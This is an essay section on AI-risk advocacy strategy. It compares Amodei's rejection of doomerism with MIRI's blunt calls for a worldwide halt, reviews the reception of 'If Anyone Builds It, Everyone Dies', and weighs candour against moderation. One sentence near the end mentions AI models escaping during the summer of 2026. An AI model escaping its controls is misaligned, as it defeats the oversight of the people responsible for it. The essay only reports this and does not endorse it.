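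In January 2026, Amodei extended the criticism to warnings about AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* rejected "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. It seemed to him that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that a backlash was inevitable because they had used off-putting language and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence.

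Amodei may be right about the backlash, but he gives no evidence that the language caused it. His essay also contains another explanation: AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, and even simple restrictions are hard to impose when so much money is at stake. He also has an interest in the matter, since a company that sells AI does better if the public regards people who want to halt its work as unreasonable. But in the same essay he calls for regulation and limits on chip exports, and says stronger action may become necessary.

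Amodei doesn't entirely avoid the style he criticises. In the January essay, he describes a "rite of passage" that will test humanity, says humanity needs to wake up, and ends by hoping that people will find the strength to prevail at the last minute. Thelot finds much the same story in religious prophecy. Amodei gives the credit to humanity and to thousands of researchers, so he is not casting himself as the prophet. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, which suggests Amodei was defending a tone he already used.

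### MIRI's decision to be blunt

MIRI, by contrast, rejected advice to its communications manager to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) explained why and announced that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It had already moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication.

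MIRI chose to speak bluntly partly because many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach. According to MIRI, many of their staff privately agreed with it but said something weaker in public, so nobody was making the full case. MIRI also thought audiences were tired of political messaging and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Above all, it believed that only a worldwide halt would prevent extinction, and that legislators would pass one only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their children's. It expected a softer message to lead to a weaker law. MIRI accepted that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings for a while.

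The point about other organisations is persuasive, since a field with many diplomatic organisations can probably tolerate a blunt one. MIRI gave no evidence for its view of audiences. The argument depends mostly on the belief that only a halt will work, and someone who doubts that has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of being blunt.

In the strategy, MIRI was blunter about the danger but more modest about its own role, giving up much of the "save the world" framing. In 2010 critics had heard Yudkowsky suggest that the planet's safety depended on him and one or two colleagues. Now MIRI was asking governments to prevent the disaster. It also said it was not trying to increase Yudkowsky's fame, "quite the opposite", and hoped to find another spokesperson.

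*Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a post by a former English teacher called Mitch, sets out the rules that MIRI's communications team tries to follow. Staff should sound as alarmed as the situation warrants and no more, label guesses as guesses, and avoid arguments they know to be weak. They should ask for what they think is necessary, without asking for more as a bargaining tactic. Mitch admitted that these high standards had slowed the team down and that its output over the previous six months was disappointing.

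A reader of the post objected that MIRI was overstating what anyone could know. The reader argued that experts disagree widely about how hard it is to make AI safe, and that saying everyone will die lets opponents mock the speaker for false certainty. The reader thought it would be alarming enough to say that experts are split and nobody knows whether humanity would survive. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that MIRI speaks for itself and has never claimed to represent a consensus. This reply answers the charge of dishonesty but doesn't settle which message would persuade more people.

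### How reviewers received the book

MIRI's largest test of blunt messaging was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. MIRI (2025) reports that it reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. The book's website quotes praise from people outside the AI safety community, including the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the book sober and highly readable.

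Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were mixed. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in The New York Times, while The New Yorker put it on a list of the year's best books so far. Euan Lawson, a medical journal editor and the sort of educated outsider the book needed to reach, wrote in an article of the same title that the message sounded so melodramatic that it was almost embarrassing to repeat (Lawson, 2025).

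Other reviewers separated the warning from the people giving it. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) reminded Guardian readers that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said that all that matters about such a book is whether its claim is correct. For these two reviewers, opinion of the speaker did not carry over to the cause, as multifoliaterose had feared in 2010 that it would.

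Some of the most disappointed reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already took AI risk seriously. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought the book more accessible and "marginally less condescending" than its authors' earlier writing, but less coherent. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should have been a wake-up call but was a chore to read. It also compared Yudkowsky to a figure in Greek tragedy because he set out to save the world from AI and his warnings instead made the technology more attractive to others. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the book lacked the clear explanation of why experts are worried that the reviewer had hoped for. These complaints are mostly about the quality of the explanation, so a gentler title would not have addressed them.

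Neither sales nor reviews show whether the book changed anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI are more likely to buy a book with that title, and book reviewers are few and unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after the Harvard talk about the book in March 2026, the median attendee put the risk from unimpeded AI development at 70%. That is very high, even for a self-selected audience.

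### Broadening the base

Other advocates think the movement should talk less about extinction and more about what already worries people. Transformer made this argument in April 2026, starting with a protest held in San Francisco the month before against the AI race. An AI-generated picture of the protest showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The real protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with signs about GPUs and about being "consistently candid".

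According to Transformer, the field deliberately avoided the public because its members feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason for this fear, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But staying quiet left a gap for others to fill, including an industry-backed political fund that has reported raising more than $75 million. In a survey about the field's mistakes two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained mainly that it argued too theoretically and was too insular.

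Transformer suggests starting with lost jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks, and letting those concerns lead to the larger one. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, said people feel these concerns now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet". The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues is consistent with this approach, since jobs came first and children second. Starting with these concerns would also change who joins, because a nurse or a lorry driver can speak for a campaign about jobs without feeling responsible for the survival of the species.

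MacAskill's objection about beef and chicken applies here. People who join a campaign to protect jobs may be satisfied with retraining grants or a tax on automation, while companies keep building superintelligence. A campaign for children's safety might similarly end with age limits on chatbots. Those laws may be worth having, but advocates who fear extinction would have spent their effort on a different problem. A campaign to protect jobs by slowing AI development would fit their purpose much better, because success would reduce both dangers.

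Changing the message can also make it insincere. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* reports that some people who work with AI companies suspect certain kinds of mass activism are wrong in themselves, and observes that arguments popular on LessWrong don't win landslides. Advocates who worry about jobs can say so sincerely, but one who privately thinks jobs hardly matter and campaigns on them anyway is doing what Zabel found dicey, which is drawing people in with one concern in the hope that they will take up another. The simplest remedy is for the movement to include people who care about jobs and let them speak for themselves.

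### Candour or moderation

Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) finds it suspicious that both sides in the dispute between MIRI and its more cautious allies say what they honestly believe and also think their own message is better public relations. Yudkowsky's defenders likewise argued in 2010 that candour attracts the best allies.

The case for moderation is that advocates will need help from officials, professors and company engineers, who can stop answering an advocate they think is a fanatic. Also, if an advocate says that AI will kill everyone soon and ten years pass without a catastrophe, people will be harder to convince after that, when the danger may be real. A moderate speaker who turns out to have understated the danger can raise the alarm later without having lost credibility.

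The case for candour is that listeners judge a danger partly by how the people who know about it behave. If someone believes AI will probably kill everyone but asks only for a reporting requirement, a listener may reasonably conclude that things aren't so bad. Moderation can also mislead other advocates, who hear each other sounding calm and assume that few share their fear. Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon in September 2026 had such force partly because he said publicly what outsiders thought Anthropic's staff would only say in private.

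Much of the disagreement over tone is about policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that blunt speech has a 2% chance of bringing about a worldwide halt that removes 90% of the risk, while moderate speech has a 40% chance of producing a modest law. Blunt speech then removes 1.8% of the risk on average. Moderate speech removes 0.4% on average if the law removes 1% of the risk, and 4% if the law removes 10%. Two people could therefore agree completely about how audiences react and still choose different tones, because they disagree about how much a modest law would help. MIRI thinks modest laws are nearly worthless, so it has little to lose by being blunt.

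The calculation leaves out how each group affects the other. Amodei thinks blunt advocates provoked a backlash that hurt everyone who wanted regulation. But a group demanding a worldwide halt could equally make a group demanding safety tests look reasonable. Nobody has good evidence for either effect in AI.

The events of September 2026 come closest to testing both styles, and they don't clearly favour either. Coxon's stark posts reached a huge audience, but the AI models' escapes that summer may have helped as much as the wording did. Amodei had warned against grandiosity and doom for two years, but Vance's jibe about Frankenstein still targeted company leaders like him. An experiment could compare two versions of a call for a halt, one with the claim that everyone will die if companies build superintelligence and the other with the claim that experts are split on whether humanity would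 survive. MIRI's critic and its employee were arguing about that choice, and the more effective version could differ between voters and the officials who write the laws.
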